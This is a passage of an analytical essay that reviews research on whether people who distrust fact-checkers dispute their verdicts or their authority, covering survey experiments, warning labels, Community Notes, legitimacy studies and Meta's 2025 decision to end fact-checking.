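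Other work suggests that people's sincerity about false claims depends a great deal on the subject. In *Telling The Truth About Believing The Lies*, Berinsky (2018) tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers about whether Barack Obama is a Muslim, among Republicans, and whether members of the federal government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance, among Democrats, but none worked. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people hold the belief that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election more sincerely than any other political misperception that researchers have measured. They contrast it with Trump's earlier claim about millions of illegal votes in 2016. Since the same politician made both claims about similar fraud, evidence that people were insincere about one false claim is a poor guide to the next. The experiments on unemployment figures are probably the wrong comparison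 for the many election claims that fact-checkers rule on, including the Threads post that PolitiFact rated "False".

People can also answer sincerely without holding a firm belief, such as when they pick "true" on a hunch and change their mind the next day. Graham and Yair point out that a test for expressive responding gives an incomplete picture of whether people believe their answers.

### Who decides which answers earn the money?

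A more serious problem with payment is that somebody has to decide which answers are correct. The survey doesn't name a fact-checker, but the researcher acts as one, usually relying on an official source. Peterson and Iyengar, for example, asked whether the virus was man-made in a Chinese laboratory and, as they note, marked the answers by the scientific consensus of the time. A respondent who wants the money therefore has an incentive to give the answer he expects the researcher to mark correct, whether or not he believes it. Yair and Huber have raised this objection, as have Malka and Adelman (2022) in *Expressive Survey Responding*, who also question whether the payment experiments are good news for democracy.

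The objection also applies to Prior and colleagues' polite message. Before asking respondents for accurate answers, the researchers told them that the government gathers economic statistics and said they wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. A suspicious respondent could reasonably take that as a request for the government's figure.

Paying people for correct answers can hide a factual dispute. Carl thinks the Threads post is true and that PolitiFact has no business rating it. If a pollster offers him a dollar for the correct answer, he may say "false", because he can guess who will decide which answer is correct. The pollster would conclude that Carl had known the post was false all along and had only been loyal to his party. Carl would then appear to agree with Omar, who does think the post is false, although neither of them has changed his mind. To avoid a version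 of this problem, Allen and colleagues chose not to pay their raters for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because payment would have let critics accuse the crowd of the same liberal bias.

In the invented example, suppose 6 of the 16 Republicans who switched their answer for money think the government faked the unemployment figures. They know the official figure and will repeat it for a dollar, but they still believe unemployment rose. The expressive part of the gap is then 10 points instead of 16, and the sincere part is 22 instead of 16, but the pollster's table would look the same.

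Payment pushes people towards the official answer, so the error mostly makes the parties look closer than they are. Bullock and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they first appear. Peterson and Iyengar's are stronger evidence of disagreement, because their participants had a reason to repeat the official answer and most of the gap remained anyway. Some of that gap will be guesswork, though, because Peterson and Iyengar didn't pay for "don't know" answers.

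One way around the problem is to pay people for predictions, since nobody has published the answer yet. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Matthew Graham used this design, which he calls "betting on the future", to study views of the economy after Trump's election win and found no evidence of expressive responding. In *Partisan Expressive Responding*, a review of two decades of research, Graham (2026) calls for experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers.

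Even a bet needs someone to settle it. If the payout depends on a government statistic, a person who expects the government to doctor it should bet on the figure they expect to be published rather than the one they believe is true.

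## Do people who distrust fact-checkers still believe their verdicts?

Researchers can also show people a verdict and see whether their answers change. People who think fact-checkers get the facts wrong should keep believing a post after seeing a warning label on it, while those who object only to fact-checkers' authority may well believe it less, however much they resent the label.

Martel and Rand tested this in 2021 and 2022 in 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Everyone saw a mix of true and false headlines. Some people, chosen at random, saw warning labels like Facebook's on most of the false ones, and the rest saw none. In ten experiments people rated how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share them.

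The headlines came from lists that included some pleasing to each party. In the first two experiments, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, each person saw 24 headlines from a list of 140 that also included politically neutral ones. Sixteen of the other experiments showed each person 12 headlines from a list of 108. Martel and Rand ran those sixteen on eight recruitment websites, so the results are less likely to reflect the habits of one site's users.

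On average, the warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) adds that the labels worked even on people in the bottom quarter of trust scores and on those furthest to the right. The researchers saw no sign of a backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more.

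Among the most distrustful people, the labels had about 47% of their average effect on belief (12.9 divided by 27.6) and about 68% of their average effect on sharing. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the average includes the distrustful people, who pull it down. If they make up a quarter of the sample, and everybody would believe the headlines equally without labels, the other three-quarters must have reduced their belief by about 32.5% to produce the 27.6% average. The distrustful people's reduction would then be about 40% as large as everyone else's. The same calculation for sharing gives 61%. A comparison with only the most trusting people would give even lower figures.

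A 12.9% reduction could come from a few people who stopped believing the headlines altogether or from many who became slightly less sure, so it isn't the share of people who changed their minds. People who already disbelieved a headline could hardly change. Omar, who accepts PolitiFact's verdict on the Threads post but not its standing, might have thought the post silly before he saw any label. If so, he would add nothing to the label's measured effect. The experiments measure how much labels persuade people, which is less than how much people agree with the labels.

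### Why a distrustful person might respond

Martel and Rand offer five explanations for why people respond to labels from fact-checkers they say they distrust. These explanations differ in what they imply the distrust is about.

People may accept that a particular headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general. This is close to the position of Omar, who disputes fact-checkers' authority but not their facts. But someone could also think fact-checkers are usually wrong and just happened to get this headline right, in which case he would dispute their facts on other headlines.

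People who distrust fact-checkers may avoid sharing labeled headlines because they worry about their reputations. Martel and Rand cite earlier work by Altay and colleagues, who found that sharing false news harms a person's reputation, and sharing something with a warning label could look worse. Someone with this worry may not share the headline but still believe it, and so still disagree with the fact-checker about the facts. This explanation fits sharing better than accuracy ratings, since friends don't see survey answers. It might also be why the labels kept more of their effect on sharing than on belief. In an earlier version of the analysis, Martel (2023) found that trust in fact-checkers affected how far labels reduced belief, but found no evidence that it affected how far they reduced sharing. The belief results are therefore better evidence than the sharing results that distrustful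 people accept the verdicts.

People may say they distrust fact-checkers only for show, in which case they sincerely dispute neither the fact-checkers' authority nor the facts. According to MIT Sloan's account, the party gap in trust is wider among well-informed people entirely because of Republicans' lower trust, since knowledge of the news and analytic thinking made no difference among Democrats. That would fit Republicans repeating their leaders' attacks on fact-checkers, but it would fit sincere disagreement with the verdicts just as well. If the distrust were all for show, though, the labels should have worked as well on distrustful people as on anyone else. They worked less well, so at least some of the distrust is probably sincere.

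Some people may trust fact-checkers' skills but not how they choose what to check. They dispute fact-checkers' authority but could accept every verdict. They would have had less reason to object in these experiments than on Facebook, because the headlines came from politically balanced lists. If many distrustful people think this way, the experiments may overstate how well labels work on them elsewhere.

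The last explanation is that a label prompts people to look again at the headline. They may notice that the wording is odd or that they have never heard of the website, and decide for themselves that the headline is false. They would then agree with the verdict without giving the fact-checker any authority.

One way to test whether people judge a labelled headline for themselves or take the fact-checker's word would be to put warning labels on true headlines. People who judge for themselves should mostly ignore a misplaced label, while people who take the fact-checker's word should start to doubt the headline. Martel and Rand labelled only false headlines, which both groups would doubt, so their results can't be used to tell the groups apart.

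Another possibility is that participants can see from a label which answer the researchers think is right, and some may give that answer without believing it. Paying people for correct answers creates a similar problem, though the temptation is presumably stronger when money is offered.

### When labels don't work

Not every experiment has found that labels reduce belief. Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter’s Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, showed 318 Americans 30 headlines as tweets. Ten were true and twenty were false, and half of the false ones carried the tag "This claim has been disputed". Democrats, Republicans and independents all believed the tagged false headlines about as much as the untagged ones. Democrats, but not Republicans, were less willing to share the tagged ones.

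The experiment was small, and the researchers had not planned the comparisons between parties in advance. They also tagged the same ten headlines for every participant, so if those headlines were more believable than the others, this could have hidden an effect of the tag.

A more basic difficulty is that "disputed" means only that somebody disagrees with the claim, which isn't a verdict on whether it's true. A person who believes the claim may already know that others disagree. Carl, who thinks the Threads post is true, could agree that it is disputed without believing it any less. Blanchar and Norris (2024) cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which "disputed" reduced belief in false headlines only slightly, and by less than "rated false" did. The tag in Lees and colleagues' experiment also didn't mention fact-checkers, so distrust of fact-checkers is not an obvious reason for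 ignoring it.

*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* describes a 2022 American experiment in which Twitter's tags for state-run media had no effect on belief in false claims, apparently because people rarely noticed them. Fact-check labels, however, did reduce belief. Not noticing tags can't be the whole explanation for Lees and colleagues' result, since Democrats must have noticed the "disputed" tags to share those headlines less.

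*Asymmetric adjustment* (Jennings and Stroud, 2023) used a more realistic setting, an imitation Facebook feed with four real news stories and one piece of misinformation, in two studies of 1,262 and 1,586 people. Some people saw a label calling the false story disputed or false, and others saw a fact-check among the "related articles". An earlier summary, *How Partisanship Affects Fact-Checking on Facebook* (Jennings and Stroud, 2021), reported that Democrats and Republicans respond differently to fact-checks, and recommended strong wording. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lists Jennings and Stroud's work among studies suggesting that labels work less well on conservatives than on liberals.

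Lee and colleagues also describe an experiment by Morris, Morris and Francia, in which 1,284 people took part and the fact-checks came from a non-partisan source. Again, conservatives were harder to persuade. The researchers suggested that conservatives might have less trust in institutions that call themselves non-partisan, which would make this a dispute over authority. But whether people recognised the truth depended mainly on how well it fitted what they already believed, which looks more like a dispute over the facts.

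A weaker response among conservatives is consistent with Martel and Rand's results, since they also found a weaker response among people who distrust fact-checkers. The findings on Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election are harder to reconcile. Blanchar and Norris tested "disputed" tags on these claims, and PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* reports that some of his supporters believed the claims more when they saw the tags. But in surveys from around the 2020 and 2022 elections, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that even Trump's supporters changed their views about fraud after seeing fact-checks.

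The results may differ because a fact-check gives reasons and a "disputed" tag does not, though the two teams also surveyed different people. Lavigne and colleagues' result suggests that people can still respond to evidence even if they believe in the fraud as sincerely as Graham and Yair found.

### Accepting the correction and keeping the candidate

A person may also accept a verdict without changing his other opinions. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, using realistic fact-checks of claims Trump made in his convention speech and in a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of him. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Trump's supporters believed the claims more than Hillary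 Clinton's supporters did and changed their minds less.

Coppock (2023) describes a similar pattern in the wider research. Fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate, though the improvement fades gradually. Their effects on attitudes to the politician being checked are "minuscule at best".

A politician's steady poll ratings therefore don't show that his supporters reject the verdicts on what he says. They may think all politicians exaggerate, or care more about his policies. A Trump supporter who says "He got that wrong, and I'm still voting for him" has no factual dispute with the fact-checker. He might still tell a pollster that fact-checkers are biased, perhaps because he thinks they make too much of things that don't matter. But supporting Trump isn't the same as distrusting fact-checkers, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about distrustful people.

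### The same verdict from somebody else

If distrustful people respond less to fact-checkers' labels, the reason could be who gives the verdict or what it says. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the verdict the same and changing the source. Suppose Carl still believes a Threads post after PolitiFact calls it false, but changes his mind when a source he likes says the same thing. His resistance must then have been at least partly about PolitiFact's authority. If he still believes the post no matter who calls it false, his dispute is more likely to be about the facts.

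Neither result would be conclusive. Carl may distrust every source the researchers try, or he may think nobody should rule on other people's posts. He may also believe a source he likes because he thinks it knows more about elections, not because he thinks it has more right to judge.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) used this design with 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter. Each person saw eight posts, four of them false. Some people saw no labels, while others saw warning labels on the false posts, attributed to fact-checkers, the platform, other users or an AI tool. On a trust scale from −1 to +1, fact-checkers' labels lowered trust in the false posts by 0.12, other users' labels by 0.11 and the platform's by 0.10. The differences between these three sources are small enough to be chance.

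Horne asked about trust in news organisations but not in fact-checkers. Among people with low trust in news organisations, the platform's labels had no clear effect. Fact-checkers' labels lowered their trust in false posts by 0.21 standard deviations and other users' labels by 0.20, so replacing fact-checkers with ordinary users would not have made the labels more persuasive to this group, even though it might seem the most likely to be won over by the change. The same people responded more than twice as strongly when the label named an AI tool, which is evidence that part of their resistance was to the human sources and not to the verdicts.

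Other research also finds that Republicans' doubts extend beyond one kind of fact-checker. MIT Sloan reports that they trusted fact-checkers less whether the organisations leaned left or right. infoDOCKET's *Journalistic Interventions Matter*, which reprints findings by Jia and Lee, says that Republicans rated every type of fact-checking label as less effective than Democrats did, whether it came from fact-checkers, news media, algorithms or users. They may have meant only that the labels don't work on other people.

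Lee and colleagues made the fact-checker's politics as obvious as they could. In April 2024 they showed 216 Americans, about half liberal and half conservative, six real and six false headlines. One group saw warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker" on the false headlines, after reading that it leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false. A second group saw the same warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite leaning, and a third saw no warnings. Actual fact-checkers from different parts of the political spectrum had already debunked all the false headlines.

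Conservatives who saw no warning rated the accuracy of false headlines favouring their own side at an average of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.87 with a warning from the conservative Red Fact-Checker and 3.19 with one from the liberal Blue Fact-Checker. The liberal fact-checker therefore had about 83% of the conservative one's effect (a fall of 1.52 points against 1.84), even though the conservatives had just read that it was biased against them. Liberals rated false headlines favouring liberals at 3.77 without a warning, 2.46 with one from their own side's fact-checker and 2.37 with one from the other side's.

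This is fairly strong evidence that people can accept a verdict from a fact-checker they consider biased, but weaker evidence that the bias makes no difference. Each group had only 30 to 38 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two fact-checkers. The fact-checkers were also invented, and a conservative who has been annoyed by PolitiFact for ten years may resist its verdicts more than those of an organisation he has just heard of.

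Conservatives did respond to the source of the warning. They already doubted false headlines that favoured liberals, rating them 2.45 without a warning, but a warning from the liberal fact-checker lowered this to 1.73. Lee and colleagues suggest that a source may seem more objective when it corrects its own side. They found no such effect among liberals.

Earlier studies disagree about how much the source of a correction matters. According to Lee and colleagues, Berinsky found in 2015 that people were more willing to dismiss a political rumour when the correction came from an unlikely source. Two years later, Swire and colleagues attributed corrections of Trump's false claims to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website. The source mattered only to Republicans who didn't support Trump, and they responded most to corrections from other Republicans. Lee and colleagues point out that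 politicians and fact-checking websites differ in expertise as well as politics, so Swire and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

The finding that fits worst with theirs comes from a preprint by Reinero, Harris and colleagues, which Duke, a co-author, describes in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*. Corrections usually worked, but people were more likely to resist the correction when it came from members of the other party. A Republican may dismiss a Democrat's correction as partisan argument, but see a left-leaning organisation as biased yet still checking facts. If so, the role of fact-checker carries some authority even with people who doubt the fact-checker's fairness.

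### Other people's word or reasons

One way to win over somebody who distrusts fact-checkers is to change the source. A fact-checker can also give its reasons, as PolitiFact does by publishing its sources, so that readers can weigh them without having to accept its authority. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) compared the effects of these two approaches in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*.

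The researchers showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts from X, half of them misleading. One group saw no fact-checks. A second group saw each misleading post flagged as misleading by expert fact-checkers, and a third saw the same flag attributed to community fact-checkers. A fourth group saw real Community Notes from X explaining what was wrong with the posts. People rated how trustworthy each fact-check was and how misleading each post was. In the table, trust runs from 0 to 1. The other columns show how much higher the posts' average "misleading" rating was, on a scale of 0 to 100, than in the group that saw no fact-checks.

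| Fact-check on misleading posts | Average trust in the fact-check | Rise among Trump supporters | Rise among Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 5.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 5.5 points | 6.4 points |
| Community note with reasons | 0.63 | 8.1 points | 11.0 points |

Replacing experts with the community as the source lowered trust slightly, by about 0.01 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and posts. Replacing an expert flag with a community note raised trust by about 0.05. Since people trusted the community, if anything, less than the experts, the gain must have come from the reasons given in the note.

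The notes also lacked the flags' blunt warning, and its absence might have made them seem more trustworthy. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 675 people, some of whom saw the warning and the reasons together. Combining the two experiments, they estimated that adding reasons to a community flag raised trust by 0.053, roughly four times the effect of changing the source. The estimate was higher for Trump supporters (0.067) than for Biden supporters (0.035), though a comparison across two experiments is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

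More surprisingly, the two columns on the right show that Trump supporters changed their ratings of the posts by the same amount whether experts or the community had flagged them. Biden supporters responded about 2 points less when the flag came from the community. In this experiment, then, the source's authority seems to have mattered only to Biden supporters, who gave more weight to the experts. Trump supporters responded less to the experts than Biden supporters did, but not because they preferred to hear from ordinary users. If Community Notes turn out to persuade Republicans better than Meta's old labels did, the reason will probably be the explanations in the notes more than who writes them.

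People also trusted fact-checks less when the misleading post favoured their own side (an average of 0.58) than when it favoured the other (0.62). That gap is about three times the effect of changing the source. The experts and the community were the same throughout, so people's trust seems to have depended partly on whether they liked the verdict.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, which reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, found that fact-checking can make people warier of true information as well as false. A fall in belief could therefore reflect general suspicion rather than acceptance of a verdict. But general suspicion can't easily explain the results of Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment or Lee and colleagues'. In the first, people who saw expert flags on the misleading posts rated the other posts about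 5 points less misleading than people who saw no flags, apparently because they took the lack of a flag as information too. In the second, the warnings didn't clearly change ratings of real headlines. People in both experiments seem to have taken the warnings as information about particular posts.

The experiment probably shows notes at their best. X users with differing views had already approved every note, and every flagged post was misleading. On a real platform, some posts get no note and some get a bad one. The participants were also probably better educated than most social media users.

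Explanations didn't raise everyone's trust, either. Among people who said they rely little on fact-checks, replacing an expert flag with a community note made no clear difference to trust, which rose by only 0.005. These people are probably the closest in the sample to Martel and Rand's most distrustful group, and neither a different source nor an explanation made the fact-check more trustworthy to them. Some may disagree about the facts, while others may object to anybody ruling on what people post, which a better explanation would not address.

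## Do people reject an authority because they dislike its decisions?

Carl thinks PolitiFact was wrong about the Threads post and that it has no right to rate posts. Either opinion could have led to the other. He may have already disliked PolitiFact, perhaps because politicians he admires attack it, and dismissed the verdict for that reason. Or he may have begun with no opinion of PolitiFact, seen it call several things false that he was sure were true, and decided it was biased. He would give a pollster the same answers in both cases.

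If his disagreement came before his distrust, replacing PolitiFact would probably not help persuade him for long, because he would come to distrust the new fact-checker too after it gave a few of the same verdicts.

### Legitimacy among the losers

Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept a body's right to make a decision. It is hard to detect in people who like the decision. For example, football fans rarely question the referee's right to award their own side a penalty. James Gibson, a political scientist who studies attitudes to American courts, made this point in the title of a 2015 chapter, *Legitimacy Is for Losers*. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) quotes his description of legitimate institutions as "those recognized as appropriate decision-making bodies even when one disagrees with ...".

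PolitiFact passes this test with Lena, who thinks it got the post wrong but still wants fact-checkers to make rulings, and fails it with Carl. Ruth accepts both the verdict and PolitiFact's right to give it, so we can't tell whether she would still accept that right after a verdict she disliked.

Americans have usually continued to accept the US Supreme Court's authority after rulings they disliked. In 2000 its ruling in *Bush v. Gore* decided a presidential election, and Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, note that people complied quickly and the Court's standing did not measurably fall. The exception is *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, reports that in March 2021, 25.5% of Americans gave no supportive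 answer to any of three questions about the Court. In July 2022, just after the ruling, 45.0% gave none, and in February 2023 the figure was still 40.7%.

That looks like people rejecting an authority because they disliked its decision. But Gibson did not survey the same people each time, so he can't show who changed their minds.

He also describes how people who dislike a ruling lower their general opinion of how well the Court does its job, and may in time forget the ruling but keep the low opinion. If the same happens with fact-checkers, someone who can't name one wrong verdict may still distrust PolitiFact because of verdicts they disliked years ago.

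Americans learn to respect the Supreme Court when they are young, and in Gibson's 2023 survey people's attitudes to the rule of law predicted their support for the Court better than their opinion of *Dobbs* did. Few people grow up with any feelings about fact-checkers, so an unpopular decision may well reduce support for a fact-checker more than it would for a court.

### Letting chance pick the decision

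The best evidence that disagreement causes distrust comes from an experiment by Pan and colleagues. They recruited American Facebook users through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and kept 93 usable responses. Each participant saw four real Facebook posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to take it down or leave it up. The researchers also randomly assigned each decision a different source, so every participant saw one attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of Facebook users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

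After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, including that the decider "can be trusted" and "should be the authority making moderation decisions". The ratings add up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

The expert panel scored highest, about 1.7 points above the user jury and 1.8 above the algorithm. Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, and agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores. One step on the five-step agreement scale raised the score by about 1.9 points, roughly as much as replacing the algorithm with the experts.

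Chance determined whether people got a decision they liked, so their earlier opinions of experts or algorithms can't easily explain this result. Many participants justified their scores only by what they thought of the post and the decision. Eight people named the expert panel as the least trustworthy decider, and two of them complained that it had performed worse in the survey, although its decisions were as random as those of the other deciders.

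The 7.4 points somewhat overstate the effect on legitimacy, because one of the five statements was "I am satisfied with the way the [moderation process] handled this moderation decision." Anyone who disliked the decision would disagree with that, whatever they thought of the decider's right to make it. But this statement could account for at most 4 points, so agreeing with the decision still raised the combined score on the other four by at least 3.4 points out of a possible 16. Pan and colleagues also found consistent results when they analysed each statement separately.

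A more serious limitation for this question is that people may not have been disagreeing about facts. Only three of the nine posts in the experiment were included as misinformation; the others were included as possible hate speech or incitement to violence. The decisions were about removing posts, so someone who agreed that a post was false could still disagree with its removal. The researchers also deliberately picked posts that divided people, and they had too few participants to say how liberals and conservatives differed.

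Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment is closer to a dispute over facts. In it, people trusted fact-checks only slightly less when the misleading post favoured their own side. But that result is a difference between the averages of whole groups, and many people in those groups will have agreed with the verdict anyway, whereas Pan and colleagues' 7.4 points is a difference between people at opposite extremes. Both effects are in the same direction, but the size of the effect for verdicts on truth remains uncertain.

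The participants also knew nothing about the deciders beyond a short description, so they may have relied heavily on the one decision in front of them. An American who has been reading PolitiFact since 2007 knows much more about it, and one more bad verdict might hardly change his opinion.

### Supposing that everyone disagrees

Martel and colleagues applied Gibson's test more directly. In July and August 2023 they surveyed 3,000 Americans about imaginary juries that would decide whether to label online content "harmfully misleading". They told every participant to imagine disagreeing with each jury's decision. Participants then rated the jury on five statements much like Pan and colleagues', this time from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

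Each person rated 20 juries, which varied in who sat on them. Expert juries always had 3 members, while lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000. In some versions, the lay jurors had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Some juries discussed the content together.

| Jury | Average legitimacy rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Three domain experts, such as health professionals for medical claims | 4.2 |
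| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three professional journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Thirty laypeople from a nationally representative pool, who passed the test and discuss | 4.2 |
| Thirty laypeople, politically balanced, who passed the test and discuss | 4.2 |

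The first six juries in the table did not discuss the content, and their lay members had taken no test. An algorithm and the "head of the social media company (e.g. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook)" both scored lower than all of these juries, and the company head scored about the same as a coin flip.

Fact-checkers' rating of 4.1 is about neutral, which isn't bad for a body that has just made a decision the rater disagrees with. It hardly suggests that the public rejects fact-checkers' right to make such decisions.

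Republicans rated expert juries lower than Democrats did, and the gap was wider for fact-checkers than for domain experts. But Republicans still rated domain experts and fact-checkers highest among the basic juries, and they rated lay juries about the same as Democrats did. If Republicans objected more than Democrats to anybody ruling on posts, they should have rated lay juries lower too.

Republicans rated the best possible lay jury, a large one that had passed the test and could discuss the content, above expert juries that could also discuss it. Democrats still preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally. This comparison groups fact-checkers with journalists, whom people in general rated well below the other experts, so it may understate how popular fact-checkers are with Republicans.

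Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object to the experts themselves rather than to expertise. Their main evidence is that Republicans, like Democrats, generally rated lay juries higher when the jurors had to pass the knowledge test. People who thought knowledge was useless or a sign of snobbery would not have rated those juries higher. The natural explanation is that Republicans suspect professional experts of political bias and would prefer other people with the same knowledge.

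The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Passing a test of news knowledge is very different from working as a fact-checker, and a Republican could value a passing score but doubt that a career in fact-checking teaches people much. For politically balanced juries, the researchers found no evidence that the test raised Republicans' ratings. They also asked participants whether each jury "has the skill to make accurate moderation decisions", but did not analyse the answers in the paper. The case would be much stronger if Republicans rated fact-checkers' skill as highly as Democrats did but still rated their legitimacy lower.

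### One disagreement or a hundred

Pan and colleagues show that disagreement contributes to distrust. Martel and colleagues find a gap between the parties even when they tell everyone to imagine a disagreement, which suggests that disagreement with the latest decision doesn't fully explain the gap. The rest of the gap isn't necessarily distrust of the authority itself.

Asking people to suppose they disagree with one decision doesn't make them forget earlier ones. A Republican who has objected to fact-checkers' verdicts for ten years would still have those objections in mind when answering the survey, while a Democrat who has seldom objected would have few. The party gap could therefore be due entirely to past disagreements, which would have left Republicans with the kind of low general opinion that Gibson describes.

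People may also have imagined different mistakes. Martel and colleagues didn't say whether the jury had wrongly labelled a post or failed to label one it should have. Republicans might picture fact-checkers labelling a true post, while Democrats picture them missing a false one. Most people would probably resent the first mistake more, even if they thought equally well of fact-checkers beforehand.

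Pan and colleagues measured how a decision changed people's view of the decider. They didn't measure whether people who already distrusted the decider were more likely to think its decision wrong, and both could easily be true. In Martel and Rand's experiments, warning labels reduced belief in false headlines less among people who distrusted fact-checkers. Distrust may therefore leave people disagreeing with more verdicts, which would give them more reason to distrust fact-checkers. Alternatively, the distrustful people may have held the false beliefs more firmly to begin with.

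People can distrust an authority even when they don't dislike its decisions. Republicans, for instance, came to trust federal agencies more once their own party ran them. But in experiments that attributed the same verdict to different sources, changing the source mostly had modest effects on what people believed, at least when the source was some kind of fact-checker.

The evidence that disagreement causes distrust is stronger than the evidence that distrust causes disagreement, although the best experiment is small and not mainly about facts. The cause probably also differs from person to person. Carl may have come to distrust fact-checkers after a series of verdicts he disliked, while his neighbour may have picked up the distrust from the radio.

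### Meta's complaints about its fact-checkers

Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025 and gave his reasons in a video. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, defended the decision on the television programme *Fox & Friends*. Between them they complained about political bias, mistakes, penalties and which claims fact-checkers selected.

Kaplan said there was too much bias in what fact-checkers chose to check, according to Sanders (2025) in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*. Sanders, PolitiFact's editor-in-chief, replies that Kaplan offered no examples or data, and that her staff check claims from across the political spectrum. Much of their work concerned scams and the rumours that follow shootings and hurricanes.

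Meta also influenced which posts were checked. According to Sanders and Catalanello (2025), in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, Meta flagged the suspicious posts that fact-checkers chose from, and it exempted politicians. But Sanders also says that PolitiFact gives priority to elections, immigration and LGBTQ+ issues. A critic could fairly answer that the parties disagree strongly on these subjects, so the choice of subjects alone could annoy one side more than the other.

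Zuckerberg went further on bias, saying that fact-checkers had "destroyed more trust than they have created". The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for fact-checkers, responded in an open letter that Poynter published. Meta had praised the network's standards as rigorous and had required its partners to pass the network's annual verification, which rules out party affiliations and policy advocacy. WOKV reports that the right-wing Daily Caller funds Check Your Fact, one of the American partners.

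These replies show that Meta had accepted the fact-checkers' credentials, but rules against joining a party can't guarantee even-handed verdicts. The network also belongs to the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, so its certificate won't do much to reassure a suspicious reader. Sanders and Catalanello quote figures Meta published in 2021, in which 63% of people who had seen its warning screens thought Meta applied them fairly. That is some evidence against Zuckerberg's claim, though opinion could have changed by 2025.

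The complaint about mistakes was mostly about Meta's own moderation systems. In the passage that Sanders and Catalanello quote, Zuckerberg said that the "complex systems" Meta had built to moderate content would affect millions of people even if they wrongly censored only 1% of posts. Sanders readily admits that PolitiFact sometimes gets things wrong, and says it publishes corrections. But neither she nor Sanders and Catalanello report Zuckerberg or Kaplan naming a false verdict.

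The fact-checkers answered the charge of censorship by pointing out that Meta chose the penalties, much as their Latin American colleagues would in 2026. Neil Brown, Poynter's president, said that "Meta always held the cards". The open letter adds that Meta never acted on fact-checkers' suggestions for less intrusive labels. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, calls this defence misleading. In its view, fact-checkers knew that their ratings gave them indirect policing powers, and Meta paid them well for using those powers. Sanders confirms that Meta was one of PolitiFact's largest sources of revenue. Reason has a point, since people who take money to supply ratings for a penalty system share some of the blame for the penalties, though not all of it, because only Meta could change the rules.

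Meta could have dealt with the penalties without ending the programme. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that same month that Meta had also stopped demoting posts as misinformation. Since Meta dropped the American fact-checkers as well, it must have objected to more than the penalties.

On its face, then, this was a dispute over authority. It could still have begun with verdicts that Meta's executives or their political allies disliked, as Gibson's account of forgotten reasons would allow. Or it could have had little to do with fact-checkers. Donald Trump had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and when a reporter asked whether the announcement was a response to his threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." A company's stated reasons may be insincere, just as a partisan's survey answers may be.

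Martel and colleagues doubt that Meta's decision to replace fact-checkers with Community Notes reflected the preferences of even its right-leaning users, since Republicans rated fact-checkers above a jury of three random platform users. But Community Notes requires approval from people who usually disagree, and Martel and colleagues did not test that rule.

That rule may help notes avoid Gibson's test. A note that people on both sides have approved will leave relatively few readers feeling that they lost. The open letter complains that many notes on X never appear because they depend on political consensus, and many of those notes would presumably have angered one side. Community Notes could therefore become more popular than fact-checkers by making fewer decisions that people dislike, without persuading any Republican or Democrat to accept a ruling they think is wrong.

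## Can the two disputes be separated when most facts are learned from others?

Omar agrees with PolitiFact that the Threads post about 22 states was false, though he rejects its right to say so. But he followed the certification of the election in the news rather than watching it in person, so he took other people's word for it while refusing to take PolitiFact's. If he also distrusted the newspapers and the election officials, he would have almost no way to know what happened, and he and Ruth might no longer agree about it.

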